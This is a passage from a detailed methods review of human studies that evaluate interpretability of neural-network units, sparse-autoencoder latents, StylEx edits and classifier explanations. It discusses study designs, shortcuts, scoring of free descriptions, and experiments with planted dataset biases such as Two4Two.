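|---|---|---|---|
| I: standard task | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II: contrasting images from similar categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III: as in II | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The directions scored higher than the neurons in every comparison, by four to nine points, and the gap was larger in deeper layers. ResNet50 scored significantly higher than VGG16 when people judged directions, but the two models did not differ significantly when people judged neurons. This complicates the finding about scale, since comparing neurons may partly measure how widely each model spreads its information across them.

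The evidence for dictionaries is good but narrow. Colin and colleagues built each dictionary from only 300 images, which they chose because all of them activated the same neuron. A dictionary for a whole layer has to cover far more variety, and they leave testing one to future work.

### How the wrong options set the difficulty

To make a correct choice, annotators need only an idea that separates the right option from the wrong one, and the idea can be much too broad. Take the earlier data set of 1,000 images, 400 of them showing animals, and the unit that is active only on the ten dalmatians. Suppose an annotator has noticed only that the reference images show animals. A wrong option drawn at random from the other 990 images shows no animal 61% of the time, and the annotator then answers correctly. The rest of the time the annotator guesses. That gives a score of 80% with two options, and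 68% when the task is to find one intruder among five images. (Nobody would overlook dalmatians, but many units respond to something subtler.)

Better wrong options would expose the mistake. If the alternative is a Labrador, the annotator has to notice the breed. Using a spotted cow instead would show whether the annotator is matching dogs or spots.

The standard two-image task, by contrast, makes the choice easier, because the wrong option comes from the images that activate the unit least and is shown beside nine similar ones. If those images show monkeys, annotators can reject the monkey and pick the other photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. Colin and colleagues therefore changed the contrasting images after their first experiment. They searched the weakly activating images for ones with the same category labels as the strongly activating ones, and used broader categories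 when they ran out. Their inspection of the trials suggested that this had only partly worked.

Some of the same researchers later measured the shortcut directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026). They replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit, so participants should have scored 50%. Participants actually scored 60.0% on units from ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from another image model, ViT-B/32.

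Models are hard to compare when their baselines differ. In the work of Zimmermann and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* subtracts the new baselines and concludes that the order reverses, because ViT-B/32 is further above its own. That conclusion is shaky because ResNet-50 also had less room above its baseline. Dividing each model's gain by the available room, as in the formula for guessing, gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. Neither calculation supports treating the original three-point lead as evidence that ResNet-50 has the clearer units.

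The same paper proposes a task that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong option. They study a unit's reference images, with heat maps that mark where the unit is active, and then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect activity. On a scale where chance is 50, a conventional classifier scored 86. DINOv2, a more capable general-purpose model of similar size, scored 71, the lowest of the six models in the study. Yet participants who wrote descriptions of units were most confident about DINOv2's, so a study based on confidence would have ranked the lowest-scoring model first. Across the six models, performance on standard vision tasks did not predict the clicking score. Six models is a small sample, but the result agrees with the earlier one on scale. The correct location is estimated from a heat map, although a different method of making the maps left the order of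 the models broadly the same.

Intruder words raise the same difficulty. Chang and colleagues suspected that the correlated topic model did badly in part because some of its intruders came from closely related topics. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) ran the task on topics from 16,917 philosophy of science articles, with philosophy students as annotators. They matched each intruder to the topic's top words in frequency, so that annotators couldn't spot it by its rarity. They concluded that in a specialised field, designers must also consider how close the intruder is in meaning to the other words.

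They also designed a deliberately hard task in which students saw eight words and said whether the words came from one topic or two. The mixed sets combined four words from each of two topics, which the researchers chose to be as similar as possible. Success on these trials shows that people can tell a topic from its nearest neighbour. A study of units could test for the same ability by taking its wrong options from another unit with similar top-activating images.

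### Four texts and an intruder

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) adapted the intruder task to sparse autoencoders for a small language model. Annotators see five short passages. Four activate the latent under test, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. Highlights mark the words or parts of words that activate the latent. The intruder has a similar number of highlights, placed at random, so that annotators cannot identify it by a lack of highlighting.

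To cover more than the strongest responses, Paulo and Belrose divided each latent's range of activity into deciles, ten groups ordered from weakest to strongest. For each trial, the program chose one decile at random, and all four activating passages came from it.

On 56 latents, human accuracy averaged 65%, where guessing would give 20%. In the highest deciles it averaged 78%. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, did the same task, and its scores ranked the latents in much the same order as people's scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.85. People mostly scored higher than the model.

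The human annotators were Paulo and Belrose. They didn't know which decile a trial came from, and they shuffled the latents to limit carryover between trials. Because each trial has a right answer, their hopes for the method influenced the results less than they would have with a rating scale. But they had designed the task and knew a great deal about how latents behave, so 65% is a score for specialists. Lay annotators might well do worse, though the study doesn't measure by how much.

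The scores for individual latents are also imprecise. Most latents' human scores are based on 10 to 20 trials, and with 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 12 percentage points. The average over 56 latents is much more reliable than any single latent's score. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the design to a model of protein structure, uses six trials for each decile in which a latent has examples, or 24 to 54 trials per latent.

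### Why extreme activations flatter a unit

Most two-image studies use only images from the ends of a unit's activation range. In the main experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, the reference images came from a unit's top 180 and the correct option from the next 20, out of more than a million. A unit might respond very strongly to dalmatians and moderately to piano keys, crosswords and football shirts. If its top 200 images all showed dalmatians, annotators would get every trial right, even though most of the images that activate the unit show something else.

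Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating the experiment on two models with less extreme options and the same reference images. When the strongly activating option came from the 99th percentile, meaning that it still activated the unit more than 99% of images do, scores with photographs dropped sharply and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. Scores with photographs fell further when the options came from the 95th and 85th percentiles. A unit's high score on the easy version also did not reliably predict a high score on the harder ones.

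The harder trials might be unfair, because a unit could do one thing when it is very active and another when it is moderately active. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activity for a sample of units had a single peak with a smooth tail, which they took as a sign that the strong and moderate responses were of the same kind. This is weak evidence, since images as different as dalmatians and piano keys could easily produce overlapping levels of activity. But even if a unit does behave differently at moderate levels, that doesn't justify the easy version of the task, because people who have seen only the unit's top images don't know what it usually does.

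The decile comparison in Paulo and Belrose's work tests something slightly different, because all four activating passages come from the same level. Accuracy was up to 20 points lower for the weakest responses than for the strongest but stayed well above chance, and for the clearest latents it remained above 75% throughout. Weak responses are therefore often coherent, though it is less certain that they are coherent in the same way as strong ones. A language model that had to find one weakly activating passage among four strongly activating ones succeeded 51% of the time, whereas the rate should have been near 20% if the latent responded to the same thing at every level. Part of the gap could come from differences in degree, such as mild irritation among passages full of rage.

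Top-activating inputs can look coherent even when the unit is a random direction. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten most activating sentences for each of 25 neurons in BERT and 33 random directions. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each of these sets and in random samples of sentences, without knowing whether a set was a top ten or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and only 14% of the random samples.

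This study also found the data-set illusion mentioned earlier, in which the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs in one source and statements about dated historical events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction is likely to hold a cluster of sentences on the same theme.

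Random directions would probably also score highly on an intruder task made from those sentences. Researchers can guard against this with little extra work by mixing random directions in with the real units and reporting both sets of scores.

### Units that people can sort but not describe

Some units may get high scores even though nobody can say what their examples have in common. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a unit interpretable.

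Paulo and Belrose count a latent as interpretable if a person grasps its meaning intuitively and can therefore tell activating examples from others. They regard written descriptions as a source of error, since a latent may score poorly only because a language model described it badly. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) adds the philosophical argument that many ordinary categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, so it makes more sense to measure how people use a category than to demand a definition. Wittgenstein's example was games, which people recognise easily even though they struggle to say what all games share.

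The case against accepting correct sorting without a description is mostly practical. An auditor who can sort a unit's examples but not describe them can't tell a colleague what to look for, and may not notice that the model should ignore the attribute. A description is also easier to refute. If it is "glasses", one batch of photographs with glasses that leave the unit inactive is enough to refute it. People who sort correctly but can't say how may also be relying on elimination or a loose resemblance, as some of Borowski and colleagues' participants perhaps were.

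If people can reliably sort a unit's examples, the unit matches something they recognise, even if the language has no word for it. Still, a high score deserves more suspicion when people cannot describe the unit. The natural follow-up is to repeat the trials with wrong options that resemble the right ones. If people still succeed, the shortcuts become a much less likely explanation. The dispute may matter little for comparisons between whole models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, people tended to describe units best in the models on which they also clicked most accurately (a correlation of 0.84, again across only six models).

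### What a correct choice leaves open

Even a perfect score on hard trials shows only that the examples share something people can see. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a unit that responds to feathers. Its top photographs would probably all show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws and a background of sky or leaves. One annotator could match the feathers and another the beaks, and the two would agree on every trial. Researchers can ask annotators which feature they are using, and *Explaining in Style* includes a naming task alongside its matching task. Researchers can also show pictures that have some of these features without the others, such as a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

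The score also leaves out the unit's effect on the model's output, as the scores for descriptions do. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, the researchers therefore measured each unit's influence separately. They multiplied the unit's activity v by the rate at which the model's class score f changes with that activity:

influence = v × ∂f/∂v

By this measure, the dictionary directions had about as much influence as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. The product is an approximation because it assumes that the class score changes at a constant rate as activity falls to zero. Switching the unit off and measuring the change in the output would be a more direct test.

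## Studies that ask people to name the attribute themselves

An annotator who sees the label "glasses" beside a set of edited faces only has to agree with it. If the annotator is instead asked "What is changing in these pictures?" and writes "glasses", they have most likely seen glasses. Lucky guesses are rarer than in a forced choice between two options, but they are still possible because people looking at faces will often write "eyes" or "hair" whatever the edit does.

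Free descriptions have two drawbacks. Someone has to decide whether "spectacles" counts as the same answer as "glasses", and annotators may recognise an attribute but have no word for it.

### How StylEx edits one attribute at a time

StylEx is the method in *Explaining in Style* that produced the glasses finding. It works like this:

1. A generator network learns to produce realistic images. An encoder learns to turn a photograph x into a list of numbers, from which the generator builds a close copy, x′.
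2. Training penalises the copy if the classifier C reacts to it differently from the original. The penalty is D_KL[C(x′) ‖ C(x)], which is zero when the two outputs match. Without it the generator may leave out details that matter to the classifier. When the researchers tried this on photographs of retinas, every generated image came out as "healthy".
3. Inside the generator are settings called style coordinates, each of which tends to control one visual property. A search program changes one coordinate at a time, in both directions, and records how far the classifier's score for a class y moves: Δ = C_y(x̃) − C_y(x), where x̃ is the edited image.
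4. The program keeps the coordinate with the largest average Δ, sets aside the images on which that edit already has a large effect, and repeats the search on the rest.

The steps so far involve no people or words. They produce a numbered coordinate with a measured effect, and people then have to work out what the coordinate changes.

The paper sets three criteria for a good result. Attributes should be visually coherent, so a coordinate that dilates one cat's pupils should dilate every cat's pupils, not shorten some cats' ears instead. Attributes should also be distinct from one another, and changing them should change the classifier's output.

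### Matching, naming and flipping

In the first test, a matching task, participants saw two animations of the same edit on the left and two candidates on the right. One candidate showed that edit and the other showed a different edit from the top six. Participants picked the candidate that matched, so guessing would score 50%. The comparison method, from earlier work, uses a generator trained without the classifier and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between the two classes.

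In a separate test without human participants, a program applied up to ten of the top edits to each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision changed.

| Classifier | Correct matches, StylEx | Correct matches, comparison | Decisions flipped, StylEx | Decisions flipped, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived age | 98.3% | 85% | 93.9% | 16.9% |
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78.3% | 83.2% | 14.3% |
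| Cat or dog | 93.3% | 65% | 25.0% | 1.0% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91.6% | 91% | 91.2% | 14.6% |

The leaf classifier is the best argument for running both tests. People matched the two methods' edits about equally well, but the comparison method's edits rarely changed the classifier's decision. A study with only the matching task would have called it a draw. The cat and dog edits were also easy to match, yet ten of them flipped only a quarter of the decisions. (Forty flipped 94%.)

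The flipping test combines up to ten edits, so it can't show that adding glasses alone would change a decision. The evidence for glasses in particular is the average Δ from the search.

A low matching score is also ambiguous, because participants may fail when an edit does different things to different faces or when two edits do nearly the same thing. The third test, the naming task, can distinguish these causes. If people use different words for one edit, it probably doesn't change faces in a consistent way. Two edits that get the same word are probably not distinct.

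For this task, a new group of participants watched four animations of one edit and described, in one to four words, the most prominent attribute that changed. For every StylEx coordinate but one, all the descriptions shared a word, and only one pair of coordinates had the same most common word. With the comparison method, all the descriptions shared a word for fewer than half the coordinates, and two pairs had the same most common word.

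### What the participants wrote

The supplement to *Explaining in Style* prints some of the answers. For the glasses edit, the six participants wrote "eyeglasses become narrow", "glasses", "bigger glasses", "glasses become smaller", "Glasses get larger" and "Glasses size". All six mention glasses, as the paper reports, but five describe a change in size or shape, whereas the researchers labelled the edit "Add/Remove Glasses". Participants also disagreed about the direction of the change, possibly because the animations loop between two images and have no obvious before and after. The study is therefore better evidence that people see the glasses change than that they see glasses being added.

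The supplement also lists this edit third for perceived age, behind skin pigmentation and eyebrow thickness, although the paper's text calls it the top one. A replication by van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Explaining in Style* used 30 people for each task. The matching result held up, at 97.8% for perceived age. In the naming task, 90% used the word "glass" or "glasses", but for an edit to skin colour the most common words were "bright" (37%), "skin" (30%) and "light" (27%). If this is the edit that the supplement lists first, people did not agree on a word for the edit with the largest measured effect.

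van de Geijn and colleagues concluded that skin colour was the only edit for which most people did not use the same word. Their own table contradicts this. For an edit that shows or hides the teeth, only 30% used the word "tooth" or "teeth", and no other word appeared in more than 10% of the descriptions. All six of the original participants had written "teeth". Six people are too few to show how often a wider group would agree.

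The instruction to name the single most prominent change also limits the result, because it gave participants no reason to mention side effects. A second question, "Did anything else change?", would help to find them.

### Turning free text into data

Suppose four people describe the glasses edit as "glasses", "spectacles", "eyes" and "older". How well they agree depends on the scoring rule. The similarities in the last column are invented for illustration.

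| Answer | Contains "glasses" | Blind coders' category | Embedding similarity to "glasses" |
|---|---|---|---|
| glasses | yes | eyewear | 1.0 |
| spectacles | no | eyewear | 0.8 |
| eyes | no | eye region | 0.5 |
| older | no | overall impression | 0.2 |
| Result | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 name eyewear | no count without a cut-off |

**A shared-word rule** counts how many answers contain the most common word. The count is easy to check, but it treats synonyms as disagreements. This may have lowered the score for the skin edit, because "brighter", "lighter" and "skin tone" could all describe the same change. Researchers therefore tend to relax the rule. In the StylEx supplement, "eyeglasses" counts as "glasses", and a cat edit scores five out of five for "Eye/Pupil" although three people mentioned the pupil and two the eye. Both decisions are sensible, but researchers should write such rules down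 before they see the answers, because otherwise they may accept looser matches for their own method.

In **blind coding**, two people deal with synonyms by sorting the answers into categories, working separately and without knowing which method or edit each answer describes. They need a written guide that decides unclear cases in advance, such as whether "eyes" is close enough to "glasses" and whether "bigger glasses" and "smaller glasses" agree. The researchers then report how well the coders agreed, usually with a statistic such as kappa that corrects for chance. A third person can settle disagreements.

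Coding can also be too lenient. In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts* (2022), 59 non-experts wrote 295 descriptions of how an original image differed from a reconstructed one, and the researchers judged 98% of them valid because they described differences that were easy to see. This criterion excludes nonsense, but one person could write "colour" and another "texture" about the same pair of images, and both answers would count as valid.

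**Text-embedding similarity** needs no coders. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, and a program computes the cosine of the angle between two lists, which is near 1 for answers that people use in similar contexts. Agreement among n people is the average over all pairs:

agreement = [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} cos(u_i, u_j)

Here u_i is the list for person i's answer. If "spectacles" also has a similarity of 0.5 with "eyes" and 0.2 with "older", and "eyes" and "older" have a similarity of 0.2, the average similarity among the four answers above is 0.4. This average means little by itself, because "eyelids", "eyelashes", "eyebrows" and "pupils" might well have a higher one even though they name four different things. Opposites such as "bigger" and "smaller" also tend to get high similarity, because people use them in the same sorts of sentences.

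For a study as small as StylEx's, blind coding is the best choice, since two people can sort a few hundred short answers in an afternoon. Embeddings make more sense for thousands of answers, preferably with a hand-coded sample to help interpret the scores. None of the three methods can detect answers that crowd workers had a chatbot write.

### Agreement within and between concepts

*ConEx* gives its similarity score a useful baseline. Its description task follows a protocol from *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), which had 157 participants. Besides the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same concept, the researchers computed the similarity between descriptions of different concepts from the same class of images. The first should be high and the second low. Participants also did a matching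 task with five candidate concepts. These are the results for the ConEx method and two earlier ones:

| Method | Concepts judged recognisable | Correct matches | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 49.5% | 58.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 62.3% | 34.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| ConEx | 70.5% | 72.1% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The gap between similarity within a concept and similarity across concepts is only 0.08 for MCD, against 0.24 for ConEx, because people described MCD's different concepts in similar words too. Similarity within a concept is nearly as high for MCD as for ConEx, so that measure alone would miss most of the difference. People can also say they recognise a concept without being able to match it correctly. Participants said they recognised 62% of MCD's concepts but matched only 34% correctly. A single random pick would be correct 20% of the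 time, and the task allowed up to three picks.

ConEx had an advantage, however, because each of its concepts starts as a phrase. It asks a language model for visual attributes of each class, such as "floppy ears" for golden retrievers, and keeps those that a segmentation program can find in the photographs. ACE instead starts by clustering pieces of images, and a cluster may not have a name. ConEx's concepts are easier to name, but the naming task can't show whether the classifier itself breaks dogs down into these attributes.

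The similarity scores also leave out concepts that participants didn't recognise, because nobody described them. A method with two clear concepts and eight meaningless ones could score very well on similarity, so studies should report the share of recognisable concepts alongside the similarity score.

A larger study tested whether the names people choose match those assigned automatically. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, built an image model around a sparse autoencoder and automatically named each latent by searching a large vocabulary for the closest word or phrase. Annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk then saw a latent's five top-activating images, with the active regions marked, and wrote a name of one or two words or answered "NA". The task had 1,000 questions with five annotators each. Paying annotators $0.10 an answer cost about $500 before fees.

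The names people gave were more similar to CFM's names than to names drawn at random from CFM's list (p < 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶). This test is easy to pass, because even a name as broad as "vehicle" would be much closer than "turtle" to people's names for a latent that responds to sailing boats. With several thousand answers, even a small difference can also produce a tiny p-value. A harder test would replace the random names with those of the most similar latents, or compare the similarity between people's names and CFM's with the similarity between two annotators' names for the same latent.

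### When people cannot name it

Without an "NA" option, annotators who see no pattern have to guess, and their guesses end up in the data as descriptions. The instructions in the StylEx supplement mention no such option. They also tell participants that some attribute changes in all the images, but a test of coherence should check whether one does.

*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011), an early study of naming, describes a system that proposed a way of dividing a set of images and displayed 45 of them in order, from one side of the division to the other. The annotator either named what changed, for example "cloudiness", or rejected the division as unnameable. Parikh and Grauman deliberately did not require people to agree on the name, because they wanted to know whether an attribute could be named at all.

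They also collected names from 20 crowd workers for each division, along with a rating of how obvious the attribute was. According to their supplement, a division counted as "named" if the average rating was at least 3. This is weaker evidence than agreement, since 20 people can each find a different attribute obvious. But Parikh and Grauman also asked whether the attribute increased or decreased from left to right. Asking StylEx's participants a similar question, with images in a fixed order, would have shown whether they really disagreed about the glasses.

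An "NA" option creates a new problem because it is the quickest answer to give. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded participants who answered "NA" to almost every question, which left 107 people. Most of the excluded participants were probably careless, but some may have been honest people with high standards, and removing them makes the latents look easier to name.

Random questions help to distinguish careful annotators from careless ones. Of the 1,000 naming questions, 908 showed real latents and 92 showed images and regions drawn at random from different latents. A careful annotator should answer "NA" far more often to the random sets than to the real latents, while a careless one will answer it equally often to both. The comparison also helps to identify people who find a name for everything. A separate task, in which people rated how closely two concepts were related, mixed 990 real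 pairs with 110 random ones. In the rating tasks, the researchers excluded anyone who gave a random question a score above 3, but the naming task had no equivalent rule.

The random sets also provide a baseline for the study. If people name 85% of the real latents and 60% of the random sets, most of that 85% reflects a willingness to write something. People will inevitably name some random sets, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found a pattern in 14% of random samples of sentences.

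Even a well-designed "NA" option can't show whether annotators see no pattern or just lack a word for it. The StylEx researchers avoided this problem by using only faces, cats and dogs for the naming task, because lay people were more likely to describe these in similar words. They ran neither a naming task nor a matching task for their retinal disease classifier, although StylEx's edits flipped all of its decisions. The researchers themselves labelled those edits, with terms such as "Exudates" and "Cotton Wool". A lay annotator might correctly describe exudates as "yellow dots", but that answer would score badly under a shared-word rule. Eye doctors could do the naming task properly, and lay people could still do the matching task. If lay people matched the edits well but answered "NA" when asked to name them, they would probably be missing only the word.

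## Studies in which the right answer about the model is known

People can name what an edit changes without learning whether the classifier relies on it. To test whether people learn something true about a model from an explanation, researchers need a fact about the model that they can check without relying on opinion. In the strongest studies, researchers train a model on data with a planted bias, measure how much the model relies on that bias, and then ask people who have seen an explanation whether the model relies on it. Other studies use facts that are easier to obtain, such as whether a prediction is correct or what the model outputs on a new input.

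### Peeky and Stretchy

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) created the Two4Two data set for a study of this kind, *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* Its computer-generated images show two types of abstract animal, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs is always in the same extended position, while the other pair is further in on a Peeky and further out on a Stretchy.

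A number from 0 to 1 sets the position of the movable legs. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't show which animal is pictured. Without this overlap, a model could classify every image from the legs alone. The program also controls the animal's colour (from red to blue), the shape of its blocks (from cubes to spheres), its posture and the colour of the background.

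The researchers planted two biases:

- **Colour** helps where the legs don't. Within the overlap, Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Further from the overlap the colours gradually even out, which makes the bias hard to see.
- **Shape** goes with the class but adds no information. Clear Peekies mostly have cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly have round ones, but within the overlap the shape is random.

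Background and posture have no connection with the class.

### Measuring reliance one attribute at a time

A model may not learn a bias in its training data, so the researchers checked by comparing the model's outputs on pairs of images that differed in only one attribute. The model gives each image a score, whose sign decides the class and whose size indicates the confidence of the prediction. For each attribute, the researchers recorded how often the change flipped the class and how far the score typically moved. They also computed R², the share of the variation in these score changes that a straight-line relationship with the attribute explains.

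| Attribute changed | Class flipped | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |

In the study's answer key, legs, colour and shape are relevant to the model, and background and posture are irrelevant. Whether shape counts as relevant depends on the measure used. Bending the animal flips the class almost as often as changing the shape of its blocks does, and rotating the animal moves the score more than changing the block shape does. Only R² clearly separates shape from bending and rotation, because changing the shape tends to push the score in a consistent direction, while bending and rotation raise it in some images and lower it in others.

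Defining relevance as a consistent effect is sensible, but a participant could also reasonably call posture relevant. Researchers who copy this design should decide which measure defines relevance before they write the answer key.

### Three ways to explain the same model

The model was an invertible neural network, which can turn an image x into a list of numbers φ(x) and turn such a list back into an image. It classified 96.7% of test images correctly, and its score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list:

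f(x) = wᵀφ(x) + b

This makes it easy to produce counterfactual images, which show how an input would have to look for the model to give a different score. The program takes a step of size α along the weights and runs the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(x) + αw)

The step changes the score by exactly αwᵀw, so the researchers could choose α to reach any score. One group of participants saw rows of these images, each running from an image classified with certainty as Peeky to one classified with certainty as Stretchy.

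A second group saw concepts that were found automatically. The method splits the activity of one of the network's middle layers into ten components, much as the dictionaries described earlier do. The researchers kept the five that correlated most with the model's score, though even these correlations were fairly weak (0.21 to 0.34). Participants saw each concept as a set of example images with the corresponding regions highlighted.

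The third group saw a plain grid of 50 images, sorted by the model's score into five columns. The column labels ran from "very certain" for one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" for the other. This baseline uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can run the model can make it. An explanation method is worth the effort only if people learn more from it than from such a grid.

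### Screening and preregistration

After more than ten pilot studies, the researchers settled on three tutorial videos, each less than four minutes long, about the animals, machine learning and the explanation that the participant would see. The example explanations in the videos showed different biases from those in the study, so they didn't give away the answers. A written summary and a comprehension test followed each video. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes (legs, colour, background, shape and posture) was relevant to the system and wrote a sentence to justify each answer. Random guessing would get 50% of the judgements right on average.

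Sixt and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Participants needed fluent English, an academic degree and an approval rate of at least 90% on earlier work. Pay averaged £11.45 an hour, including £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test twice, skipped a video or ran out of time. In the main study, automatic rules of this kind removed 145 people before the researchers had 240 complete responses.

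The researchers preregistered the study by publishing their hypotheses, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting data. This prevents them from choosing tests or exclusions to suit the results. One exclusion rule still required judgement. Two people read the written answers and excluded participants who had copied and pasted them or had seriously misunderstood the task. They first agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.64) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

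Of the 80 people shown each type of explanation, this last step removed 18 who saw counterfactuals, 9 who saw the grid and 21 who saw concepts. A confusing explanation will produce more confused answers, and removing those answers improves its score. The results may therefore slightly understate how well the grid did relative to the other two.

A preliminary study with the grid alone had confirmed that the task left plenty of room for a better explanation to help. Of the 43 participants who passed the screening, 86% recognised that the legs were relevant, but only 49% recognised that colour was.

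### What people learned from each explanation

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the main study:

| Explanation | Participants kept | Overall | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of inputs and outputs | 71 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 62 | 84.5 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Automatically found concepts | 59 | 32.2 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 |

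The researchers had predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid, but the overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). Counterfactuals helped people find the legs and the colour bias but misled some of them about the background. These comparisons of individual attributes were not preregistered, but they remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

The background misled people because its colour changed slightly in the counterfactual images. The researchers trained a second network to read attribute values from images and used it to measure the changes. Within a typical row, the legs' position changed by 0.66 on its scale from 0 to 1, the shape by 0.62, the animal's colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. Of the participants who mentioned the background in their justifications, 29 saw no change and 21 noticed one. Of those 21, 12 concluded that the background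 was relevant and 9 thought the change was too small to matter.

Those 12 people reasoned sensibly. A counterfactual is meant to show what has to change for the model's prediction to change, and the images don't show how large a change must be to count. A study that only asked people to name what changed would have marked "background" as correct. StylEx's edits have the same problem with side effects, but here the researchers knew that the background didn't matter and could count the people it misled.

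The concepts did far worse than the grid (p < 0.001), and worse than guessing on every attribute. Confusion alone would give scores near 50%, so people who scored 32% must have shared wrong beliefs. Most people wrongly called the background (81%) and posture (68%) relevant, and only 32% correctly called colour relevant.

The written answers partly explain this. Many participants expected the highlighting to cover a relevant feature completely and consistently, so they rejected the legs when the highlighting covered the whole animal. Highlighting also can't separate colour from shape, because both occupy the same part of the image. It is harder to see why so many people chose the background, since at least one participant pointed out that some rows highlighted the animal but not the background.

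The justifications also show why colour was hard to find with any explanation. Some participants expected a relevant attribute to separate the classes perfectly, so they dismissed colour after seeing a few blue Stretchies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Others wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue, and they coped better with the exceptions. People who expect a strict rule can therefore miss a statistical tendency even when an explanation displays it accurately.

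### When nobody says what to look for

Two4Two gives participants a list of five attributes to consider. An engineer inspecting a model before release has no such list and may never think of the attribute that matters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how much this matters. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task, such as a hospital's tag that appears only on X-rays of children in one age group. The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, j. They then measured each model's reliance on the added signal:

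spurious score = P(model predicts j after the signal is added | model did not predict j before)

A model with a score above 0.85 counted as spurious. A model with scores below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

Heat maps often highlighted a signal that the model ignored. The researchers computed how closely each heat map resembled an ideal map that marked only the signal, on a scale where 1 means identical. For one simple method on the dog photographs with tags, the average similarity was 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that ignored it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from that whether the model relied on it.

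In the experiment with people, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. One group heard about possible spurious signals and the other did not. Some participants saw heat maps, some saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, and some saw only predictions. Others saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies. These are the median ratings:

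| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject a model that relied on a spurious tag, and that only TCAV led informed participants to reject it. TCAV's success is unsurprising, since someone has to suspect the tag and collect examples of it before the method can test for it.

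The conclusion is slightly too pessimistic about the uninformed group. With heat maps or TCAV, their median rating fell from 4 for normal models to 3 for spurious ones, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. Those shown explanations seem to have hesitated over the spurious models, though a middling rating of 3 would not stop a release.

The rating scale is also an indirect measure of whether people noticed the signal. In pilot studies for Two4Two, people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. The researchers asked for a reason with each rating, and counting how many people mentioned the signal would be more direct.

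A reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown spurious correlations. It uses a computer to compare explanations from spurious and normal models. The two findings can both be true, because a person who sees only one model's explanations may not notice anything wrong, even if the two sets of explanations differ measurably.

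### Are planted biases too artificial?

Real biases are rarely as simple as the ones in these studies. A skin-tone bias in a face classifier may be hard to separate from the effects of lighting, camera quality and age, and people bring their own expectations about faces. Real biases may also be much weaker than one that makes a model switch its answer more than 85% of the time when a tag appears. Performance on Two4Two might therefore be a poor predictor of performance on photographs.

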